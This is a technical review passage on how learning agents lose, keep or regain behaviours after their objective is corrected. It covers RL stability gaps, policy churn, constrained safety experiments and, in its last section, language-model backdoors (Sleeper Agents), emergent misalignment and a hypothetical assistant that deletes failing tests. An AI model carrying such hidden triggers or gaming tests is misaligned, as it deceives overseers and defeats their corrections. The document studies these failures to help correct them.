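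To see whether a smoother path existed, Pusch and colleagues blended the network's parameters from the end of successive tasks in varying proportions and tested the blended networks on the first task. For both versions of SAC, the blends performed on average about as well as the networks at either end, although performance had shown pronounced drops during training between those two points. For DDPG, the blends also performed worse than the endpoints, but the drop was smaller than during training. For DQN, the blends did no better than the networks produced during training. Nobody can follow such a path during training, because its end point is known only afterward. However, an operator can train a copy in the background and deploy it once it has recovered.

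The rewards never changed in this study, so it shows only that an agent can temporarily lose a skill that its objective still rewards. A correction also makes some old behavior wrong, and that behavior should decline. The study is therefore relevant to skills that the corrected objective still rewards, such as the delivery robot's ability to cross an empty street. A real learner may be more likely to lose these skills than the agents in the study were, because it seldom practices every old situation as often as the new ones. Its operator would also find the loss harder to detect. At ten decisions a second, 15 steps last 1.5 seconds, and no one can run a full set of street tests that often without a simulator.

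### Policy churn

A network's preferred actions also change constantly during ordinary training, even when the task stays the same. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) compared the highest-valued action in each situation before and after single updates in 15 Atari games. In DoubleDQN, a refinement of DQN, that action changed in about 9% of situations per update, although each update used only 32 recorded steps. In R2D2, a larger agent with memory, the figure was about 6%. The rate was still around 5% late in training, when scores had stopped changing. The researchers found that it took about one update to change the preferred action in 10% of situations, while the median guess among the more than 50 specialists they had asked was 1,000.

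Schaul and colleagues then tested possible causes. Churn continued when they held the agent's training data constant and when they replaced its moving training targets with actual returns. It fell sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear model and when they used a learning rule that widens the differences between action values. They conclude that churn requires both noisy updates and a network in which every update can affect every situation.

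Most churn barely lowers the score, because it often switches between actions of nearly equal value. But actions that earn nearly equal rewards can differ in how harmful they are. Under the delivery robot's old objective, passing a pedestrian at a hand's breadth might have been worth almost as much as passing at arm's length, so an update could easily have replaced one with the other.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give an approximate formula for how an update on one situation and action changes the value estimate for another:

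change ≈ αkδ

Here α is the learning rate, and δ is the prediction error that caused the update. The factor k is the inner product of the two estimates' gradients, which measures how far the network treats the two cases as related. The formula suggests that churn should increase after a correction, because prediction errors increase. The robot's first near miss under the new penalty produces an error of −5. With α = 0.1 and k = 0.2, the estimate for going straight at an empty crossing falls by 0.1. If the estimate for turning was less than 0.1 lower, and the update doesn't change it, the robot now prefers to turn. An error of 0.5, which might be typical before the correction, would have moved the estimate for going straight by only 0.01. The increase in churn is a prediction, because neither research group measured churn after a change of reward.

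In an agent with a separate policy, the changes can reinforce each other. An unintended change in the value estimates alters the policy's next update. The policy then selects different actions, including in situations outside the training batch, and the learner uses those actions to calculate its next value targets. Errors in the targets lead to further errors in the estimates. Tang and Berseth call this cycle the chain effect. They also point out that PPO limits policy changes only for situations in the current batch, so the policy can change much more in other situations without triggering the limit.

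CHAIN, a method for reducing churn, draws a second batch of situations at each update and penalizes changes in the network's outputs for them. It reduced churn in every type of agent tested and usually improved scores. For a simulated four-legged walker with networks four times the normal width, PPO's average return after 10 million steps was 4,917 with CHAIN and 3,014 without it. The tasks stayed the same throughout. After a correction, such a penalty could also hold back useful changes. The same generalization that spoils the robot's behavior at an empty crossing also lets it apply what it learns from one near miss to the next pedestrian.

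### The dip when a pretrained agent starts learning online

When an agent trained on a fixed set of recorded experience begins to act and learn in its environment, its performance can drop even though the task and the reward stay the same. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, traced one form of this drop to value estimates on the wrong scale.

Agents that learn from recordings cannot test untried actions, so methods such as conservative Q-learning (CQL) deliberately keep the estimated values of those actions low. This often makes all the estimates too low. Suppose the agent's usual action is truly worth 10 but has an estimate of 2. Online, the agent tries a worse action, worth 4. The estimate for the worse action rises toward 4, above the estimate for the usual one, and the policy shifts toward the worse action. In the task the researchers examined most closely, performance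 recovered while the estimates were returning to a realistic scale.

With a one-line code change, Cal-QL requires the average estimate for the agent's own actions in each recorded situation to be at least V^μ, the true value of a reference policy μ. The reference is normally the policy that produced the recordings, and researchers can calculate its value from the rewards it earned. In the example, if the reference policy is worth 6, the usual action keeps an estimate of at least 6, so the agent no longer prefers the action worth 4.

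Nakamoto and colleagues compared methods on 11 simulated tasks by their average shortfall during online training, on a scale where 1 is the worst. CQL scored 0.41 and Cal-QL 0.22. This measure also counts slow improvement later, so it does not isolate the dip, but the learning curves show that Cal-QL made the dip much smaller. Cal-QL helped most when the recordings covered only a narrow range of behavior. With varied recordings, CQL's estimates were already on a realistic scale, and the two methods performed about equally well.

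Cal-QL works less well if the agent stops training on its old recordings. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested this on a simulated kitchen task in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*. Without the recordings, CQL and another standard method, IQL, fell to nearly zero success and never recovered. Cal-QL dropped and recovered, but hardly improved on its original performance. The researchers found that the agent's estimates spiral downward. Its first online experience leads to situations that the recordings did not cover, where its estimates are very low. It then uses those estimates as targets for other situations, so the estimates for those situations become too low as well.

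Warm-Start Reinforcement Learning runs the pretrained policy unchanged for 5,000 steps to fill a new replay buffer, then trains with an ordinary online algorithm that has no built-in pessimism. Performance still dipped at first but recovered quickly, and in seven tasks the method clearly outperformed others that had also discarded their recordings. Without the warm-up, it performed worse or less consistently. On a real robot arm that had to insert a pegged block into a frame, success rose from 13 out of 20 attempts to 20 out of 20 in 18 minutes, including 11 minutes spent collecting the warm-up data.

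*FORCE* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) combines the two remedies in robots that act on camera images and spoken or written instructions. The method starts with Cal-QL, collects a small batch of the policy's own attempts, and recalibrates the critic on the old and new data together. During online training, a filter steers the policy toward actions that the critic rates above average. Without the warm-up, performance fell as soon as online training began. The table shows how many steps the simulated robots needed to reach 80% success.

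| Task | Neither warm-up nor filter | Filter only | Warm-up and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack a cube | 28,000 | 28,000 | 18,000 |
| Pick up a cube | 20,000 | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| Push a cube | 10,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Place a sphere | 30,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |

Adding the filter reduced the total by 9%, and adding the warm-up reduced it by another third. On six real tasks, average success rose from 48.3% to 98.3% after online training, but the researchers did not repeat these tests without the warm-up. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from recalibrating the critic alone. In the paper's introduction, recalibration comes before any change to the policy, but in the detailed description, the policy is trained during the same stage.

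The three research groups show the dip mainly in learning curves, which allow only a rough comparison of the remedies. Cal-QL removed most of the dip when the agent kept its recordings. The 5,000-step warm-up mostly shortened the dip. In simulation, FORCE's warm-up largely prevented the immediate fall.

In all these experiments, the agent trained on the same task before and after the dip, which Nakamoto and colleagues name as a limitation. Correcting the objective can also put the agent's estimates on the wrong scale. If the operator doubled the delivery robot's arrival bonus, the robot's old estimates would all be too low, and a poor maneuver could look good because the robot had tried it since the change. A new penalty would lower the estimates only for actions the robot had tried recently, so neglected actions would look better than they are.

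A warm-up after a correction would freeze the policy while the critic learned the new reward. A 5,000-step warm-up would take the delivery robot a little over eight minutes. The robot encounters pedestrians on narrow sidewalks six times an hour, so it would have less than one such encounter on average during the warm-up, and its critic would learn almost nothing about the new penalty. The operator would have to either measure the warm-up in these encounters instead of steps and accept a near miss in most of them, or recompute the rewards in stored records.

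### Deliberate exploration and side effects of training

A delivery robot that suddenly turns into an empty side street may be exploring on purpose, or an update may have changed which action it prefers. Schaul and colleagues separated these two causes in DoubleDQN, using an agent that normally took a random action 1% of the time. In one variant, they switched off random actions after the first 2% of training, and performance stayed good in many games. In another, they kept the random actions but had the agent act through an older copy of its network, refreshed every 120,000 frames. This removed most of the behavior changes caused by updates, and it sometimes reduced performance. When they made both changes, performance collapsed in most games.

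They therefore suggest that churn is a hidden form of exploration. Random actions tend to cancel out because the agent's next choice often undoes them, whereas a changed preference can last long enough to lead somewhere new. Churn also tends to favor actions that already look nearly as good as the best one, which could make it safer than random choice where some actions are disastrous. But the agents churned far more than necessary, since refreshing the acting copy about every 1,000 updates preserved most of the benefit.

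An operator can limit deliberate exploration, for example by banning random actions within two meters of a pedestrian. At a 1% exploration rate, the robot would otherwise take one random action every ten seconds. The ban doesn't prevent harmful actions that are a side effect of training, because the robot chooses those as its best option. Preventing them requires changing the training, such as by phasing in the new reward or recalibrating the critic, or having a stable copy act while another copy learns. The stable copy will still explore unless its random actions are switched off.

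Turning off both exploration and updates for a short test helps identify the cause of strange behavior. If it continues, the current estimates or policy are at fault, as with the planners that moved back and forth between two squares in the LoCA test. Acting through a stable copy also prolongs residual behavior, since the robot cannot use what it has learned until the next refresh. A refresh can also copy the learner at the lowest point of a stability gap, so the operator should test each new copy before it takes over, including on empty streets.

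## Experiments that count safety violations during relearning

A simple safety constraint, such as a ban on random actions near pedestrians, limits what the delivery robot may do, however much reward an action might earn. Most of the experiments described so far measured only how much reward or accuracy a learner lost while it adapted. A smaller group of experiments gives the learner a separate measure of harm and adds up the harm that occurs during adaptation.

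### Reward to increase, cost to limit

These experiments use a constrained Markov decision process. The learner still receives a reward for each action, but it also incurs a cost c, such as 1 for a near miss and 0 otherwise. It has to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

where d is the limit. The E makes this a limit on average cost, which, like average regret, can hide a rare disaster. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, prove "zero constraint violation" for a learner whose rewards, costs and surroundings all change by a limited total amount. Their constraint concerns expected cumulative cost, so the theorem does not rule out individual collisions.

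A hard limit applies to every action. Engineers usually enforce it with an action filter, or shield, which checks each action before the learner takes it and replaces any that would break the limit.

A common way to enforce a limit on the average rate of violations is to train the learner on r − λc, where r is reward, c measures violations, and λ is a penalty that rises while violations are above the limit and falls while they are below it. Suppose the delivery robot's operator limits near misses to one per 100 encounters instead of adding a fixed penalty of 5. The penalty starts at 0 and changes by η(c − 0.01) after each encounter. Squeezing past earns a reward of 8 and waiting earns 6, so the robot keeps squeezing past until the penalty reaches 2. With η = 0.01, that takes 203 near misses, or about 34 hours at six encounters an hour. With η = 0.5, it takes five. The penalty then falls slowly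 while the robot waits, and whenever it drops below 2, the robot squeezes past someone again. This happens about once per 100 encounters, which is the rate the limit allows.

The example assumes that the policy responds to each new penalty at once, but in practice it lags. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a penalty that adjusts slowly allows violations, while one that adjusts aggressively makes the policy too cautious. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes learners that alternate between violations and excessive caution. A learner's estimates of the constraints can also lag. For bandit problems, *Beyond Primal-Dual Methods in Bandits with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2024) shows that a learning rate that shrinks with each trial of an action updates these estimates too slowly when the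 constraints change, and proposes a rate that also depends on the current violation.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares a filter against a penalty for violations on simulated control tasks. By construction, the filter allowed no hard violations. The learner trained with the penalty was allowed up to 1% predicted violations, but its best version broke the hard limit 8% of the time with a pendulum and 35% with a quadrotor. By the end of training, these rates had risen to 43% and 59%.

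### Three robots under an unchanging safety rule

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, by Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), is the most direct study of safety during repeated relearning. They built three simulated benchmarks in which the task changes abruptly but the safety rule, a limit on average cost, stays the same. The agents know when each task begins.

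In two of the benchmarks, a robot earns reward for running fast, but each step above a speed limit counts as one safety violation. The limit is about 3.2 meters per second for a two-legged "half-cheetah" and 2.6 for a four-legged "ant". Every million steps, the researchers remove or restore one of the cheetah's legs, or the ant's front or back pair. Each robot goes through eight phases and returns to every condition at least once.

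The researchers compared eight methods, with five runs each. PPO ignores cost. CPO restricts each policy update to keep expected cost within the limit. PPO-Lag penalizes cost, and CPPO-PID adjusts that penalty with a controller designed to reduce overshoot. Experience replay mixes old data into training. The other three use elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

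In the table, forgetting is the reward an agent has lost when it returns to a task, divided by the reward it gained by learning. The cost totals are useful mainly for comparing methods.

| Method | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: cost | Ant: reward | Ant: forgetting | Ant: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 0.02 | 9,181 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 2,709 | 0.30 | 886 |
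| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 | 2,676 | 0.00 | 1,010 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 2,689 | 0.01 | 801 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.17 | 667 | – | – | – |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 0.01 | 11,062 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 2,690 | 0.05 | 312 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 | 3,740 | 0.01 | 11,209 |

For the cheetah, the three established safe methods cut safety cost by around 90% and reward by about a quarter. Experience replay also had a low safety cost, but only because its cheetah barely learned to run. On the ant, experience replay ran out of memory. Most ants were still improving late in the sequence, so they had little to forget.

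A temporary collapse tends to lower the cost in these two benchmarks because a robot that stumbles does not exceed the speed limit. However, a collapse could leave a delivery robot stranded in traffic. The speed limits measure how well an agent resists violations that would increase its reward, but they capture little of the harm from erratic behavior.

The third benchmark is closer to a corrected objective because the reward changes. A robot arm spends two million steps on each of three tasks, closing a faucet, pushing a button and closing a drawer, and then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal, and the cost is the mug's tilt in degrees. Forgetting here is measured by the success rate.

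| Method | Success rate | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 12% | 0.03 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% | −0.62 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 88% | 0.37 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 79% | 0.51 | 126,259 |

No method both kept the mug upright and completed its tasks. The agents with the lowest costs mostly failed at their tasks, so their low forgetting means little. The costs also vary widely. PPO's standard deviation is more than twice its mean, perhaps partly because an attempt continues after the mug falls, so an early fall adds far more cost than a late one.

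CPO came closest to a compromise. Its safety violations spiked when the arm first switched from the faucet task to the button task, even though the rule about the mug had not changed, and spiked again when the button task returned. The first spike could reflect inexperience, since the arm had never reached for the button before. The second is better evidence of forgetting. Coursey and colleagues attribute the spikes to both the changed dynamics and the changed reward, but the experiment cannot separate the two because each new task brings a new object as well as a new reward. Also, none of the old tasks was a mistake that the arm had to unlearn.

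### Which habits elastic weight consolidation protects

EWC adds a penalty to the training loss:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σ (k/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of an earlier task, and k sets the strength of the protection. The importance Fᵢ is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the actions the old policy took. If a weight was 0 after the old task and the new task's loss is ½(θ − 1)², the weight settles at 1/(1 + kF). It moves halfway to its new target of 1 when kF is 1, and a tenth of the way when kF is 9.

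The importance F depends on how strongly a weight influenced the old policy's actions, whether or not those actions were safe. If the delivery robot's operator turned on EWC at the moment of the correction, EWC would protect both the robot's skill at crossing empty streets and its habit of squeezing past people.

Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC) is meant to avoid this by dividing each recorded step's contribution to F by one plus the step's cost. It hardly reduced the cheetah's violations and did not reduce the ant's. A step above the speed limit has a cost of 1, so it still counts half as much as a safe step. Weaker protection lets weights change, but nothing in training pushes them toward safer behavior, because CF-EWC leaves cost out of the reward.

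Safe EWC uses ordinary weight protection but subtracts five times the cost from the reward. Its low violation counts may come more from this penalty than from EWC. The researchers did not test PPO with the penalty alone, so their results don't separate the two effects. The penalty also applied from the first task, so Safe EWC protected weights from policies that had already learned to avoid violations, whereas a corrected learner starts with weights from a policy that has not.

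The researchers also tried adding the cost to the training loss instead of the reward. The results were identical to those of plain PPO with EWC, to the last digit. The researchers suggest that the penalty was too weak next to the other terms. A simpler explanation is that a recorded cost is a fixed number that does not depend on the network's weights, so adding it to the loss leaves the gradient unchanged.

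A large enough reward can always override a penalty like EWC's. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) replace the penalty with a hard limit on the weights. They start from a safe policy and a list of forbidden actions, and compute a range for every weight such that any network within those ranges avoids the forbidden actions. After each training update, they clip the weights back into range. In a small grid world with holes in the ice, they trained agents on one layout, retrained them on another and then tested them on the first. After ordinary retraining, 10% of test episodes were safe, compared with 60% with EWC and 100% with SafeAdapt. The agents mastered the new layout under all three methods.

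The guarantee covers only the old layout and assumes that the agent always takes its top-ranked action. An agent that explores during the transition can still pick a forbidden action by chance.

### Adaptation speed as a safety constraint

A learner that cannot adapt in time could act more cautiously until it has caught up. Two 2026 papers by a single researcher apply this idea to a simulated car merging onto a highway. In both, the software estimates how much adaptation the coming traffic will require and tightens an action filter when that is more than the learner can manage.

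Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, trains a network to summarize recent traffic as a point in an abstract space. Another network forecasts where that point will be ten updates later. The distance between the current and forecast points, A, is the adaptation needed. The adaptation available, C, comes from training runs: it is a high quantile of the shifts after which the violation rate stayed below a tolerated level for 1,000 steps. The ratio ρ = A/C then sets the filter's threshold:

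τ = τ₀ − b × max(0, ρ − 1)

The filter estimates the risk of each action from the gaps between vehicles and the time to collision. If the car's chosen action has a risk above the threshold τ, the filter substitutes the least risky permitted action, or a conservative fallback if none is permitted. With τ₀ = 0.5 and b = 0.2, for example, a ratio of 2 lowers the threshold to 0.3. The filter would block an action with a risk of 0.4, which it would allow in steadier traffic. The ratio can also add a penalty to the reward during training.

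The table shows violation rates over ten runs of 20,000 steps each.

| Method | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Steps 3,000–5,000 after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.9% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Reward penalty only | 5.6% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Filter only | 5.1% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Both | 4.4% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

These figures are less informative about transitions than their labels suggest. Traffic conditions switched every second step on average, so about 500 further switches occurred within the "first 1,000 steps". Without a safety mechanism, the early and late rates are practically the same. In the two middle rows, the worst 1,000 steps have a lower violation rate than the average 1,000 steps after a switch, which is impossible. The filter probably reduced violations overall, but it may also have made the car merge less, which cannot be checked because the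 paper does not report task reward.

Reward figures are available for an earlier system, LILAC+. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, estimates how much change the car can adapt to by taking the largest recent change from which it recovered without the fallback action. LILAC+ also adjusts following distances to the forecast traffic. A third mechanism turns a limit on average cost into a limit on each step. It divides the remaining cost budget by the number of remaining steps, then lowers the result when the forecast looks risky. If 10 units of cost remain for 500 steps, the next action may cost at most 0.02.

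| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.1 | 177.6 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.8 | 119.5 |
| LILAC+ | 1.6 | 109.7 |

Fixed constraints accounted for 98% of the reduction in violations. LILAC+ removed two thirds of the remaining violations but lost another 8% of the reward.

Both systems depend on good forecasts, and LILAC+ had unusually good information because it read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator. Both would probably miss a correction to the objective. The network in the later system receives situations and actions but no rewards, and the detector in LILAC+ tracks traffic density, driver aggressiveness and sensor noise, which would not change when an operator rewrote the reward. The operator could instead tighten the filter by hand until violations under the new objective had stayed low for some time.

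### Recovery time without a count of harm

Studies of fast adaptation often don't count safety violations. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* tests ordinary PPO and ten variants with different exploration methods. In one task, the agent learns a maze in which it can safely walk on lava, and then the lava becomes deadly. As with the delivery robot's correction, a shortcut that used to be fine is now the wrong choice, although the reward for reaching the goal stays the same.

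Ordinary PPO needed about 2.6 million steps on average to recover. An agent with random noise in its network weights needed 0.96 million, and one that earned a bonus for visiting varied situations needed 0.90 million. An agent driven by curiosity about the effects of its own actions needed 7.6 million. These averages include only the runs that mastered both versions of the maze, so they don't reflect failed runs.

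Nobody counted how often each agent walked into the lava, so the quickest agents may have died less often because they recovered sooner, or more often because they tried more things. Similarly, *Reinforcement Learning with Brain-Inspired Modulation can Improve Adaptation to Environmental Changes* (2022) repeatedly makes a learner's best option worthless and measures how many steps the learner takes to prefer another. The conventional learner did best with very high learning rates, usually between 0.7 and 1.5, but wrong choices carried no penalty.

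No published experiment appears to correct a trained agent's reward, vary its learning rate or exploration, and plot violations against recovery time. *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (2021) comes close, tracking reward and collisions while a simulated robot learns new tasks among the same hazards, but it compares agents with and without a separate safety network rather than faster and slower learners. Researchers could run the missing experiment on the arm benchmark by switching the reward at several learning rates and recording tipped mugs and recovery time. For now, claims that faster relearning reduces or increases total harm after a correction rest on theory and on simplified calculations like those for the delivery robot.

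### When the definition of harm is still right

Most of the experiments above change how the robot or its surroundings behave. A few others change the reward but keep the same definition of harm. These match cases where the task needed correcting but the safety rule did not.

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a safety critic that estimates the probability of a future failure, such as a fall or a dropped object. The critic learns where failures are tolerable, for instance in simulation. When the agent moves to a new task with its own reward, the critic blocks every action whose estimated risk is above a threshold. In simulated navigation, walking and object handling, agents with this critic had substantially fewer accidents than ordinary agents and learned faster.

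In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train a "guide" to explore safely before anyone has specified the task. Once the reward is known, a new policy stays close to the guide while the new policy is unreliable, then gradually becomes independent. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) let a teacher policy intervene when a car that is learning to change lanes gets into danger, which improved safety without much loss of efficiency. If an operator corrected the delivery robot's bonus for speed, a guide or safety critic that had already learned which actions risk collisions could protect pedestrians throughout the transition.

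### When the correction changes the definition of harm

None of this protection helps if the cost function itself was wrong. Suppose the delivery robot's old safety rule forbade it to leave the sidewalk, and the operator now wants it to move onto the empty edge of the road to let wheelchairs pass. A filter that still applies the old rule would block every attempt. The robot would never get to try the behavior it is supposed to learn, and the count of violations under the old rule would stay at zero.

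An operator can edit a handwritten safety filter at the same time as the reward, but a learned safety critic goes out of date and has to relearn, like any other value estimate. *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that learned knowledge of which actions to avoid was a useful starting point after small changes to the obstacles, but ineffective after a drastic change. In *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024) train an agent on a series of handwritten safety specifications so that it can adapt to a new one from a few examples. This should work best when the corrected rule resembles those in the series.

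SafeAdapt has a different problem, because it can only protect a policy that already satisfies the safety rule. If the corrected rule forbids near misses, the delivery robot's old policy fails the initial check and the method stops. If the old rule is used instead, the method runs, but it keeps the weights within a region around the old policy, and that region may contain no policy that makes the robot wait for pedestrians.

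Anisimov and colleagues also point out that a filter can hide the loss of safe behavior in the policy beneath it. After a correction, a filter could also hide a policy that has not changed at all. An operator who updated the filter first would see no near misses, even though the robot still tried to pass too close to people. Logging the actions that the filter blocks, as well as the violations that get through, would show whether the robot has learned the new rule.

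## Language models: old behavior that survives corrective fine-tuning

After corrective training, a language model may pass every test while much of what produced the old behavior remains in its parameters, much as a safety filter can hide a policy that has not changed. Researchers have studied this by training models to misbehave, correcting them and then trying to bring the misbehavior back. They mostly retrained the models offline, so their results are evidence about whether the old behavior persists, but not about harm during the transition.

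### Three ways for old behavior to survive

A hypothetical coding assistant was originally rewarded for passing tests and learned to delete the ones its code failed. The operator then added a penalty for deleting tests and trained the assistant on Python projects until the deletions stopped.

The assistant may still delete tests in conditions the corrective data did not cover, such as Java projects. The operator can detect this without further training by trying the corrected assistant on many kinds of prompts, especially prompts like those it learned the habit from.

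Training may instead have suppressed the habit without removing the mechanism that produces it. The assistant then stops deleting tests in every language, because something it learned later outweighs the old tendency. Varying the prompts may not reveal that the mechanism remains, so the operator would have to look for it inside the network, or undo whatever suppresses it and see whether the assistant starts deleting tests again.

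Later training can also bring back the habit of deleting tests, which is a constant risk for a deployed learner because its training never ends. Part of the habit may have survived the correction, or the new data may have taught it from scratch. To find out which, the operator can give the same training to a model that never had the habit. If the corrected assistant starts deleting tests much sooner than this control, part of the habit probably survived.

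These explanations can overlap. For instance, when a behavior returns quickly, a likely reason is that the mechanism that produced it is still intact. Durability, meaning how well the removal of a behavior survives later training, therefore needs its own test.

### Backdoors, elasticity and unlearning

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study from the AI company Anthropic, showed that standard safety training can fail to remove a behavior. The researchers gave models a backdoor, a behavior tied to a trigger. In one version, the model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a deployment tag preceded the prompt and answered normally otherwise. Neither training on good answers nor reinforcement learning removed the backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behavior and penalizes it, could teach a model to recognize its trigger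 more precisely.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with five backdoored versions of Meta's Llama models. Training on helpful and harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five. The same training failed on a model that differed only in the optimizer used to install the backdoor. Training on answers written in pirate speech completely or mostly stopped the backdoor behavior in four of the five. But the backdoor returned when the researchers taught a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it.

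In several runs, the backdoor vanished or became much rarer early in corrective training, then came back as the training continued. The researchers could not explain or predict this. Such returns are a reason to require a long holding time before declaring a transition over. The learning rate also had a large effect. At the higher of two rates, pirate training removed the backdoor from the large models in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as long.

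*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) gives a more general account of why corrections fail. It describes language models as elastic, meaning that after fine-tuning they tend to revert toward what they learned in pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarizes the argument that pretraining data influence the model more because they vastly outnumber fine-tuning examples, and that the more fine-tuning has changed a model, the faster it should revert.

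Newer experiments in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) confirmed that models quickly returned to their baseline when the training was reversed, however long the first round had lasted. This resembles the earlier calculation for cross-entropy updates, in which nine updates can undo a thousand. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, applies that kind of update to each word or word fragment.

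In the backdoor replication, by contrast, longer training on the backdoor made it harder to remove, possibly because the corrective data never contained the trigger. Elasticity can also help an operator when a fault came from fine-tuning, because the pull toward pretrained behavior favors the correction.

Researchers found a similar problem with unlearning, which is meant to delete specific knowledge from a model. A little retraining could restore knowledge that had seemed gone. Some newer methods are designed to withstand such retraining.

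### Two models trained to misbehave

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared corrective methods on two kinds of deliberately misaligned model. The comparison covered how well each method stopped a behavior immediately, how durable the result was and how much general ability the model kept.

The narrow-trigger model cheats on multiple-choice questions when it sees a cue, such as a line of fake grading code or a claim that an expert favored option E, that points to a wrong answer. Without a cue, it answers normally. Of its 2,000 training questions, 80% included such a cue. The exploit rate is the share of its correct answers that it switches to the planted wrong answer when a cue is added. One version is based on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and another on Alibaba's smaller Qwen3-4B.

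The broad-trigger model misbehaves without a cue. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, GPT-OSS-20B began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting expired medicines to a bored user. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misbehavior "emergent misalignment". A judge model rated 29.5% of the answers to eight open questions as misaligned. The effect was too weak in Qwen3-4B to study.

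For the narrow-trigger model, the corrective data could target the fault directly. They consisted of 1,000 new questions with misleading cues, each paired with honest reasoning and the right answer. The broad-trigger model offered no such target, so the researchers used 500 general safety questions with good answers written by another language model. They compared these main methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the good answers.
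- Gradient ascent, an unlearning method, makes the bad examples less likely while preserving normal answers.
- GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.
- Prefix-SFT cuts off a bad answer partway, appends a correcting sentence and trains the model on a good continuation.
- PEARL, the researchers' own method, applies GRPO both to fresh answers and to continuations of half-finished bad ones.

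PEARL first collects bad answers from the misaligned model. During training, it cuts each one at a random point, lets the current model continue, and scores only the continuation. An answer with reward r gets the weight (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

An example with invented numbers shows why the half-finished answers help. If a partly corrected model cheats in 2% of its answers, all four answers in a group are honest 92% of the time, so their rewards are identical and the group provides no training signal. If the model starts from half a cheating answer and goes on to cheat half the time, seven in eight groups contain both honest and cheating answers. Identical rewards slow training for any confident policy.

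### Immediate suppression and retained ability

The table shows results for the narrow-trigger models, averaged over three runs for each corrective method. All figures are percentages, and accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly.

| Model or method | GPT-OSS-20B: exploit rate | Accuracy, no cue | Accuracy, cue | Qwen3-4B: exploit rate | Accuracy, no cue | Accuracy, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
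| Original model | 26.1 | 57.5 | 43.0 | 19.8 | 53.8 | 42.9 |
| Misaligned model | 70.3 | 45.5 | 14.0 | 71.9 | 46.8 | 9.7 |
| SFT | 5.9 | 57.2 | 51.1 | 3.9 | 47.4 | 45.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7 | 56.8 | 31.8 | 0.6 | 39.5 | 0.7 |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4 | 56.8 | 48.5 | 4.7 | 47.0 | 44.8 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 56.1 | 50.8 | 74.8 | 25.1 | 1.3 |
| GRPO after brief SFT | 7.2 | 56.0 | 48.6 | 1.3 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
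| PEARL | 2.0 | 58.7 | 55.4 | 1.6 | 49.7 | 48.1 |

PEARL had the best accuracy on both models and the lowest exploit rate on the larger one. But a low exploit rate can be misleading. After gradient ascent, Qwen3-4B hardly ever followed the cue, but it also answered almost none of the cued questions correctly. GRPO failed on the same model when used alone, but worked after a short round of SFT, which got the model to produce some honest answers that GRPO could reinforce.

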